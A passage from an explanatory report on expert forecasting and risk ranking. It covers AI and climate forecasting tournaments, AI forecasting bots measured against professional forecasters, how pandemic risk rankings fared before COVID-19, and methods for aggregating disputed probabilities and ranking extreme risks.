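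The experts' higher expectations made their forecasts on climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts had forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, where the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, much like the self-rated specialists in the German and Austrian Delphi surveys, but their optimism made them more accurate in only one.

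Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. It appeared to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, and accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as inaccurate ones. Weighting the tournament's forecasts by short-term accuracy would therefore have barely changed its estimate of AI risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

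### The continuing panel on AI

A single tournament can't show how experts change their minds, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly for three years. Panelists forecast what share of the panel would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute at first presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. This was a mistake because a panelist who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most will choose something else. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a blogger known as titotal explained the error.

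The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave from April and May 2026 that repeated a question asked nine months earlier about AI's importance by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Argument had hardly moved the superforecasters in 2022, but by 2026 events had brought them most of the way to the experts' position.

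The superforecasters had come to expect earlier dates than the experts. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The definition of AGI was demanding: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the labour cost. Each group gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

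The shortest-range forecast already looked too low before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a person about an hour and a half, according to the research organisation METR. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added a new Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the length kept doubling every four to seven months, the rate that the UN panel cites, it would reach roughly 7 to 12 hours by the end of the year. Forecasters in both groups seem to expect the trend in AI task length to slow, but so far it has continued.

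### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on identical questions about the coming months. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals won by 20 points per question, which on a yes-or-no question is roughly the gain from giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% instead of 50%. According to Metaculus, the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points over the summer, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

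The Metaculus results are also a clean test of choosing forecasters by record, because the organisers pick the bots on one set of questions and compare them with the professionals on another. In the spring, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse, and by the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12, because taking the median did not offset so many weak members. Selection should help more here than in Cooke's studies, because bots probably differ more in skill than vetted panel members do, and Metaculus had about 200 questions on which to compare them.

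Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark by July 2026. The institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and adjusted them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reasonably objects to this fixed baseline, although the company's business is superforecasting. De Neufville (2026), who has worked with one of the AI forecasting companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September.

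Neither people nor AI systems have clearly beaten prediction markets. *The copier line* looks at 527 ForecastBench entrants who could see a market price when they answered. Of these, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably did better. An organiser may not need a panel if there is a liquid market on the exact question, but such markets are rare for technologies 20 years away.

### Language models as panellists

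AI forecasts are cheap, which makes language models attractive as panelists. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes a panel made up entirely of them, weighted by Cooke's method. A simple majority vote did well when all the models were strong. Cooke's weights helped most when some models were unreliable, because the test questions showed which ones, though the weights did not perform best on every measure.

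Cathy Speed and Ahmed Metwally (2025) tested Google's Gemini in a Delphi-style procedure, and it reproduced 95% of the published conclusions of human panels. This is weak evidence of judgement, because the model's training data may have included those conclusions or the research behind them. Agreement with a panel also doesn't establish accuracy, as the convergence of Delphi answers showed. A better test would use questions whose answers become known only after the model has responded, as Metaculus does.

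Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of 20 panellists have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as that of two independent panellists (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Assigning the copies different roles, such as "economist" or "virologist", helps only if it changes their errors and not just their vocabulary.

Organisers can instead publish AI forecasts beside human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gives the probabilities and reasoning of three AI forecasting companies beside those of its expert panel for six events. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can compare the two sets of forecasts, which would be impossible if the organisers had merged them into one number.

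## How expert risk rankings placed pandemics before COVID-19

People who rank rare disasters may wait decades to learn how well they did. COVID-19 tested four such rankings at once: a World Economic Forum survey, the British government's national risk assessment, a World Health Organization (WHO) list of priority diseases, and the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how prepared they are for outbreaks.

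### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveys people in business, government, universities and charities about global risks. For *The Global Risks Report 2020*, 718 people scored 30 risks in September and October 2019. They rated each risk from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to occur within ten years and on how much harm it would do, and the organisers ranked the risks by average score. Respondents scored the risks once, without discussing them.

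Infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact, below cyberattacks and a breakdown of information networks. The table shows how their ranking changed over the years.

| Edition | Place by impact | Place by likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4th | Outside the top five |
| 2008 | 5th | Outside the top five |
| 2009–2014 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| 2015 | 2nd | Outside the top five |
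| 2016–2019 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| 2020 | 10th | Outside the top ten |
| 2021 | 1st | 4th |

Ranking pandemics low for likelihood was defensible. British officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years, whereas extreme weather happens somewhere every year. The ranking for impact is harder to defend, since WHO later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

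The scores also seem to have followed the news. Infectious diseases ranked second in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic, as StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* points out. The category rose from tenth to first after COVID-19, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021), though the danger of a new pandemic can't have changed that much in a year.

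The Forum's own writers were more worried about pandemics than its respondents were. The World Economic Forum's *Going Viral* (2019), a chapter of the 2019 report, warned that changes in how people live had raised the risk of a devastating outbreak. After the pandemic began, the preface to the Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* recalled that the first edition, in 2006, had warned of a "lethal flu". These warnings were real, but when a publication discusses dozens of risks a year, at least one will nearly always fit later events. The organisers' own list of 40 issues that might get worse during 2020 did not include a disease outbreak.

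### Influenza and everything else in the British assessment

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of Britain's Cabinet Office, compiled the national risk assessment from scenarios that government departments supplied. Each "reasonable worst-case scenario" stood for a group of similar risks, and officials judged its likelihood and impact. The full assessment was secret, and the National Risk Register was its public version.

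Pandemic influenza was the most serious civil emergency risk in every assessment from 2005 until just before COVID-19, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024. The only other scenario for human infectious disease was a much smaller outbreak of a new disease.

| Assessment | Deaths assumed in an influenza pandemic | Deaths assumed from another emerging infection |
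|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in the UK had died with COVID-19, over a thousand times the second figure for 2019. Officials had based that scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed about 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health workers contained it. The health department used SARS as its only model even though the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had warned in 2013 that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of such an outbreak beyond calling it likely.

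The scenarios behind the two columns also differed in the response as well as in the disease. In the influenza scenario, nobody slowed the virus down, while in the 2019 scenario for other infections, basic contact tracing stopped the outbreak. A reader who compared the numbers had no easy way to see that they measured different things.

By a rough calculation, a scenario with 750,000 deaths and a 3% chance each year accounts for 22,500 expected deaths a year. The small outbreak would account for 200 even if it happened every year. The missing scenario, a coronavirus pandemic, would also account for 200 if it killed 200,000 people and had only a one in a thousand chance each year. Officials could have thought such a pandemic very unlikely and still given it as much weight as the small outbreak they used.

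Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than it had. The unit was small, but a third infectious disease scenario would have added little work compared with the hundreds of pages of influenza plans. Other witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. It agreed that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk. Officials had ranked the top risk correctly, but they mistakenly treated influenza as a stand-in for every other pandemic.

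### The WHO list and Disease X

WHO's list steers research towards diseases that could cause an emergency and lack good drugs or vaccines. Specialists identify these diseases through Delphi rounds, questionnaires and scoring each disease on several criteria, followed by expert review. The published list does not rank them.

The coronavirus entry on WHO's list of priority diseases became narrower in 2018, the year before COVID-19 emerged. WHO (2017) listed MERS and "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", with SARS as an example, but WHO (2018) listed only MERS and SARS. According to Healio's *WHO prioritizes 'Disease X' in R&D blueprint* (2018), the experts considered other dangerous coronaviruses in February 2018 and left them off, but said they should be looked at again the following year.

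The panel also added "Disease X" to the 2018 list, to stand for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. This makes the list difficult to grade, because any new disease that caused a serious epidemic would have matched the entry. A reviewer could count COVID-19 as a success by placing it under Disease X, or under SARS, which is caused by a closely related virus. A reviewer could also count it as a miss, because the panel had just dropped the entry that fitted best.

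WHO warns in its introduction to the list, reproduced by PreventionWeb, that it does not show which diseases are most likely to cause the next epidemic. A fairer test is whether the list led to useful research, and on that its record is mixed. In 2018 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines that had chosen its first targets from WHO's list, began funding a MERS vaccine at Oxford. The Oxford team adapted the same technology to COVID-19 in early 2020. But American government scientists, whose work on the MERS virus shaped several other COVID-19 vaccines, had started before the first list came out in December 2015. A team in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find funding for the trials.

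In 2024 WHO's experts moved from naming single diseases to assessing whole families of viruses and bacteria, so that research on one member can help against an unknown relative. Like the "Disease X" entry, this approach prepares for unknown pathogens, but it gives funders more specific research to support.

### Whether better-prepared countries lost fewer people

The Global Health Security Index ranks countries instead of risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, a centre at Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it together in October 2019. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries designed the framework, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 34 indicators, such as laboratory capacity and emergency planning. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

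The Global Health Security Index did poorly in early tests. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 rich countries by their response to COVID-19 up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd, Britain came 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the index, came last. New Zealand, 35th on the index, came first.

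Poor data caused some of this. A quarter of each country's score came from its "recovery rate", which the study lists as below 1% for Britain and the Netherlands and as 124% for New Zealand. Most patients recovered everywhere, so the low figures must reflect missing records. But other early studies also found that higher index scores were not associated with fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* reported a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between scores and deaths per million, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

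A well-prepared country might report more deaths for two reasons. It tests more people and records causes of death properly, while countries with weak systems may miss nearly all their COVID-19 deaths. It also tends to be rich and therefore to have an older population, and COVID-19 killed mostly old people.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, compares deaths 300 days after each country's first case. Among countries of similar income, a score ten points higher on the index was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. After a correction for unreported deaths, the same difference in score was associated with 7% fewer deaths, which could have been due to chance. After a further correction for age, it was associated with 10% fewer, which was only just distinguishable from chance.

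The largest of these comparisons, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), covers 183 countries and uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. It divides each country's excess deaths by the number of people the country would have lost if it had had American COVID-19 death rates at every age, so a result of 2 means that it lost twice as many people as American rates would imply. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11 before this age correction and −0.39 after it, so countries rated as better prepared tended to do better once age was taken into account.

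That result depends on which death estimates are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, and the relationship disappeared when they switched to estimates from WHO or The Economist. They prefer the first source because the other two rely more on reported deaths. But all three have to model deaths in countries with poor records, and a model that fills the gaps using the quality of a country's health system would itself create part of the correlation. NTI, which publishes the index, co-led the study.

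*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker, and mostly not statistically significant, within advanced economies and within emerging economies. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, but the simplest reading is that the index mainly separated richer countries from poorer ones.

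The index's "risk environment" category, which covers things like government effectiveness, infrastructure and public trust, held up better than the rest. In the 183-country study it had the strongest correlation with lower mortality (−0.59), and it was the only category whose correlation held with other death estimates. In 2019 the United States ranked 19th in the world in this category and Britain 26th. Those rankings were a better guide to what happened in both countries than their overall scores.

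### Three failures with different remedies

The rankings went wrong in different ways, and changing how experts score risks would fix only some of them.

| Failure | Where it happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | Britain allowed only influenza to reach pandemic scale | A pandemic scenario that doesn't depend on the type of virus |
| Right category, wrong size | Britain assumed 200 deaths from a new infection, and the Forum's respondents put infectious diseases tenth by impact | Estimates for several sizes of outbreak |
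| Right ranking, little action | Britain ranked influenza first for 15 years | Someone with the duty and budget to act on the ranking |

Britain's experience with influenza is the clearest case of a government ranking a risk highly without preparing fully for it. The briefing that Matt Hancock received on his first day as health secretary in 2018 called pandemic influenza the government's highest risk. Yet the plans dealt mainly with the consequences of mass illness, such as excess deaths, and hardly at all with stopping the spread. Emma Reed, a health official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

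In October 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, warned the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and recover from them, but unevenly to prevent them. Walport raised the issue twice more in 2014. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one.

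Successive assessments also stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim ones from two public health agencies, so it doubted that a national plan had ever existed. An outsider would have found this hard to discover. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which relies on public information, ranked Britain first in the world for rapid response to an epidemic.

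A high rank may even have done some harm, because ministers could see influenza at the top of the register, with a plan beside it, and reasonably assume that somebody was dealing with pandemics.

### What Britain changed

In January 2021 the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for the first external review of the national risk assessment. In its report that September, the Academy recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood, which officials often can't estimate with confidence. It also recommended mapping how one emergency can set off others. The lockdown showed the need for this, as British output fell by 25% between February and April 2020 and no assessment had considered the cost of the response itself.

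The government adopted part of this advice. The 2022 assessment has more general scenarios for pandemics and new infections, which corrects the category mistake, and new guidance on vulnerable groups. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found no sign of work on connected risks in the assessment. In 2024 it recommended assessing prevention as well as consequences and no longer relying on single worst-case scenarios. It also recommended that each of the four nations have an assessment that reflects its own population, because Scotland's had mostly swapped in Scottish population figures and Wales had no assessment of its own.

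In its response, the UK government says it has strengthened the risk assessment with more outside challenge, set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and designed a national programme of exercises. The committee and the exercises matter more for closing the gap between ranking risks and acting on them, because they give ministers a reason to ask what has been done about the top-ranked risk. It won't be clear whether ministers do ask until the next review or emergency.

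### What one pandemic can test

A single pandemic is weak evidence about how likely such events are, and so is a decade without a catastrophe. A pandemic within ten years is less than three times as likely under the British estimate of 3% a year as under an estimate of 1%.

COVID-19 provides little evidence about whether experts put a whole list of risks in the right order. The World Economic Forum's 30 risks make 435 pairs, and infectious diseases appear in only 29 of them. Respondents also rated the risks over a ten-year period, which runs to the end of the decade. If a nuclear weapon goes off before then, ranking weapons of mass destruction second will look justified. Reviewers examined how experts had ranked pandemics because one happened, and nobody has done the same for the risks that did not materialize.

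The index studies have more data, but their 183 countries all faced the same virus. COVID-19 was most dangerous to old people, while the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed many young adults. A virus like the 1918 one might have ranked the same countries differently, and the age correction that improved the index's results would have had a different effect.

A single event can, however, show that an upper limit was wrong. A worst case of 200 deaths was wrong once a new infection had killed more than 200 people, and bad luck does not excuse a thousandfold error in a worst-case figure. The important faults in the British assessment would have been faults even if COVID-19 had never happened. By the end of 2013, the advisory committee had said that it could not estimate the size of a new outbreak, and the chief scientific adviser had asked for more attention to prevention. In 2019, a reviewer with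 access to the files could have found both statements and asked to see the plan for SARS.

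## Ranking when probabilities are disputed and losses extreme

Experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened can differ by a factor of 50 or more. A ranking by expected loss can then depend on how the organisers combine the estimates, even if everyone agrees on the size of the loss.

### One dissenter in ten

Suppose a panel compares two interventions that cost the same. One brings a sure benefit of 10. The other would avert a loss of 5,000, but nine of the ten experts put the chance of that loss at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 5%.

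| Aggregation rule | Combined probability | Expected benefit of averting the loss | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 5 | The sure benefit |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.15% | 7.4 | The sure benefit |
| Mean | 0.59% | 29.5 | Averting the loss |

Averting the loss ranks first whenever the combined probability exceeds 0.2%, since 0.2% of 5,000 is 10. If the panel combines its estimates using the mean, the dissenter can push the probability past that threshold with any estimate above 1.1%. With the geometric mean of odds, the dissenter's estimate must exceed about 51%. With the median, the dissenter can't change the ranking, even with an estimate of 100%.

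Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the mean is the right rule if one of the experts is right and the panel can't tell which. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a 10% chance that averting the loss is worth 250 and a 90% chance that it is worth 5, which averages 29.5. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that the mean is consistent across questions and the geometric mean of odds is not. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the others 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% rather than 100%.

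Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean of odds is right when the experts' reports repeat the same evidence. It also reflects how confident the majority is, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. If the nine experts had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the expected benefit calculated with the arithmetic mean would have dropped only from 29.5 to 25.

Neither rule is right if each expert has separate evidence, because the evidence accumulates. If all ten would have said 1% before looking at their own evidence, the combined expected benefit is less than a millionth. Such separate evidence is rare, since experts on one subject have mostly read the same papers.

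The median protects the panel from a careless or self-interested answer. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a lottery ticket. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100 and the ticket looks like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case where the numbers are the same but the dissenter is right. Asked about the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, nine people guess from the sequence's length, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The organisers can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, so they have to ask the dissenter for reasons.

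Tests on ordinary questions don't show which rule for combining forecasts is best. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared rules by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where zero is perfect. The median scored 0.197 and the geometric mean of odds 0.194, with a margin of error of about 0.024. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, did not consistently beat the plain mean.

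Such tests could hardly detect an error about a rare event. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.59% worsens the Brier score by about 0.000024, a thousandth of that margin. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can help on ordinary questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that a weighted pair of weaker AI forecasters beat the strongest single one in 11 of 16 comparisons. But each comparison had more than 1,000 shared questions, and no panel has a comparable record of forecasting catastrophes.

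Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates, and publish the order that the other rules would have given.

### What a likelihood-impact grid hides

Many organisations avoid numerical probabilities by using a risk matrix, a grid on which experts rate each risk's likelihood and impact in a few bands. The cell where the two ratings meet sets the priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists uses from counter-terrorism to highway construction and notes that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), they appeal partly because people can use them with little or no data.

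The invented grid below divides likelihood and impact into three bands each, with likelihood split at 10% and 50% and impact at $1 billion and $10 billion. Each band scores 1, 2 or 3, and the organisers multiply the likelihood and impact scores.

| Risk | Chance in ten years | Loss | Expected loss | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 55% | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| K | 9% | $9 billion | $0.8 billion | 1 × 2 = 2 |
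| L | 9% | $11 billion | $1 billion | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| M | 9% | $5,000 billion | $450 billion | 1 × 3 = 3 |

J has the smallest expected loss but the highest score. M's expected loss is more than 450 times L's, but they get the same score because the top band has no upper limit. Cox calculated that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that a grid can do worse than random choice when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are rare, which is the usual pattern. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against such rankings partly because they can mask a risk that is orders of magnitude larger than the others.

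The scoring convention can also change the order. A review of 30 papers that recommend grids, summarised by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, found that some give the most serious band the highest number and others the lowest. Suppose that on a five-point scale one risk has likelihood 1 and impact 5, and another has likelihood 2 and impact 3. If 5 is the most serious, their products are 5 and 6, so the second risk comes first. If 1 is the most serious, the ratings become 5 and 1 for the first risk and 4 and 3 for the second. The products are then 5 and 12, and the first risk comes first because the lower product is more serious.

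Julian Talbot, who writes on risk management, points out that Cox concluded organisations should use grids with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Organisers can fix much of the problem by making each band ten times as wide as the one below it and adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. The order then roughly follows expected loss, though the expected losses of two risks with the same total can still differ by a factor of up to 100.

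### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

Ranking extreme risks remains difficult even when every probability and loss is given a number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate any cost-benefit calculation, however unlikely they are. He called this result the dismal theorem.

1. The value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption C approaches zero. Weitzman writes its value as C^(−η), where η is the same quantity as in the discounting formula. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a society that has lost 99% of its consumption.
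2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and catastrophes supply almost none.
3. Prior knowledge doesn't rule out a very large spread. Allowing for that possibility gives the probabilities a fat tail, which means that they shrink slowly as outcomes get worse. In a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, they shrink at least exponentially.
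4. Nothing limits how bad the outcome can be.

Together these premises mean that the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. If each tenfold larger loss is five times less likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If it is twenty times less likely, it adds half as much, and the total stays finite. In Weitzman's model the total grows without limit, so there is no limit to what society should pay now for one certain unit of future consumption. This can outweigh the effect of discounting.

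Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much the estimated chance of extreme warming depends on the shape of the tail. He fitted a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve to the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4%, which is 20,000 times the thin-tailed curve's 0.00007%. Evidence about moderate warming can barely distinguish the two curves.

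He also criticised how standard models value the damage from warming. The usual formula puts the loss from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. With 2% annual growth for two centuries, the world would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times. A panel that used this formula would rank extreme warming as a minor problem whatever its probability.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, disputed most of these premises. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that if the value of a dollar has no limit, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a hit. He argued that the value must have a limit, because people accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much.

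He also thinks the outcomes have a limit. He estimated from ice-core records of past temperatures and carbon dioxide that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause much more than 11°C of warming, and suggested cutting the curve off at about 12°C.

His third objection concerns how fat the tail is. In a simplified version of the model, the expected value of a dollar is infinite only if η is at least 1 + k, where a larger k means that deep falls in consumption are rarer. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. If k is 3, η would have to be at least 4, but economists usually put it nearer 2. However, the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which is a poor guide to a global collapse because the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

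His most important point for ranking is that the theorem doesn't include policies. A risk can have an infinite expected loss and still not be worth spending money on, if nothing can prevent the worst outcomes. A panel needs to know how much each intervention would reduce the tail, which it can't infer from the tail's size.

Weitzman had anticipated the point about limits. Setting a limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the limit is, and nobody can say where it should be. If consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, a dollar in the worst case is worth 10,000 times as much as a dollar today. If it can't fall below 0.1%, a dollar in the worst case is worth a million times as much.

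Nordhaus is more convincing than Weitzman about the theorem, because its infinite result depends on a premise that few people would accept in their own decisions. But Weitzman is right that cutting off the tail can determine the answer. Nordhaus's earthquake example suggests a test that any panel can run. The panel works out the best policy for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance a year, then includes those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the policy stops changing, the panel can ignore the remaining tail. If it keeps changing, the ranking depends on the cut-off, and the organisers should publish the cut-off with the ranking.

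### Tiny probabilities that swamp everything else

The asteroid example is one case of a wider problem. Suppose someone claims that a project has a one in 10^15 chance of saving 10^20 lives. Its expected benefit would be 100,000 lives, which would rank it above most health programmes, even though nobody could tell a one in 10^15 chance from a one in 10^25 chance.

Refusing to count such chances also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary*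 of the argument illustrates timidity with a person who never walks to the shops for fear of being hit by a car.

Suppose someone has a sure benefit and can repeatedly multiply it by 1,000 in exchange for reducing the chance of getting it by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about one in 500 million. Someone who prefers the original sure benefit to this final gamble has to refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity.

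People have proposed several limits, and each has a weakness.

- Ignore probabilities below a threshold. The result then depends on how the panel divides up the risks. A danger with a one in a million chance each year has about a one in 10,000 chance over a century, and a panel can push almost any risk under the threshold by splitting it into enough separate scenarios.
- Cap the value of an outcome. Losses beyond the cap then count for nothing, so a panel with a cap of a billion lives would treat the loss of eight billion as no worse.
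- Trust a claim less as its numbers get larger, unless the evidence grows too. This suits the 10^15 case, but the panel has to judge how fast its trust should fall.
- Reserve a fixed share of the budget for long shots. This limits the damage from a bad estimate but gives no help in ranking the long shots against each other.

For a panel, the threshold is the most practical of these if the organisers announce it in advance and apply it to the whole risk over the funding period. The dissenter's 5% and the majority's 0.1% are both far above any sensible threshold, so this problem doesn't justify ignoring either estimate.

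### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, where the Delphi method began, developed an approach for cases where experts can't agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts look for options that do acceptably well in many futures, rather than the best option for the most likely one.

The invented example below gives the benefits of three interventions that cost the same.

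| Intervention | No pandemic in ten years | Influenza pandemic | Pandemic of another virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine stockpile | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Early-warning network | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary clinics | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The analysts first agree with the decision makers on the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and the models that connect them. They then calculate how every option performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. At this stage nobody assigns probabilities to the futures.

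Next, a computer search finds the few conditions that best describe where an option fails. For the US Bureau of Reclamation's 2012 study of the Colorado River, RAND found that supplies to the lower basin were vulnerable if the river's long-run flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Since 2000 the flow has averaged between 12 and 13 million, and in 2022 Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, fell to its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s.

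The analysts bring in probabilities only at this point, by asking how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change the choice. In the pandemic example, the network beats the clinics if the chance of any pandemic exceeds about 14%. British officials estimate that chance at about 26%, and at that level the stockpile beats the network only if influenza accounts for more than about two thirds of the danger. A panel may find it easier to judge whether these two thresholds are exceeded than to give exact probabilities. In the example with one dissenter, the panel would judge whether the chance exceeds 0.2%.

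Finally, the analysts redesign the options to remove their weaknesses, for example by proposing a factory that can switch between vaccines, and run the process again.

For its 2012 coastal plan, Louisiana used a planning tool that RAND had built along these lines. Planners compared nearly 400 projects, such as levees, new marshland and channels to carry river sediment into the wetlands, under a moderate scenario and a less optimistic one. They chose 109 projects costing $50 billion over 50 years. They estimated that by year 50 the plan would cut expected annual flood damage by $5.3 billion in the moderate scenario and by about $18 billion in the less optimistic one.

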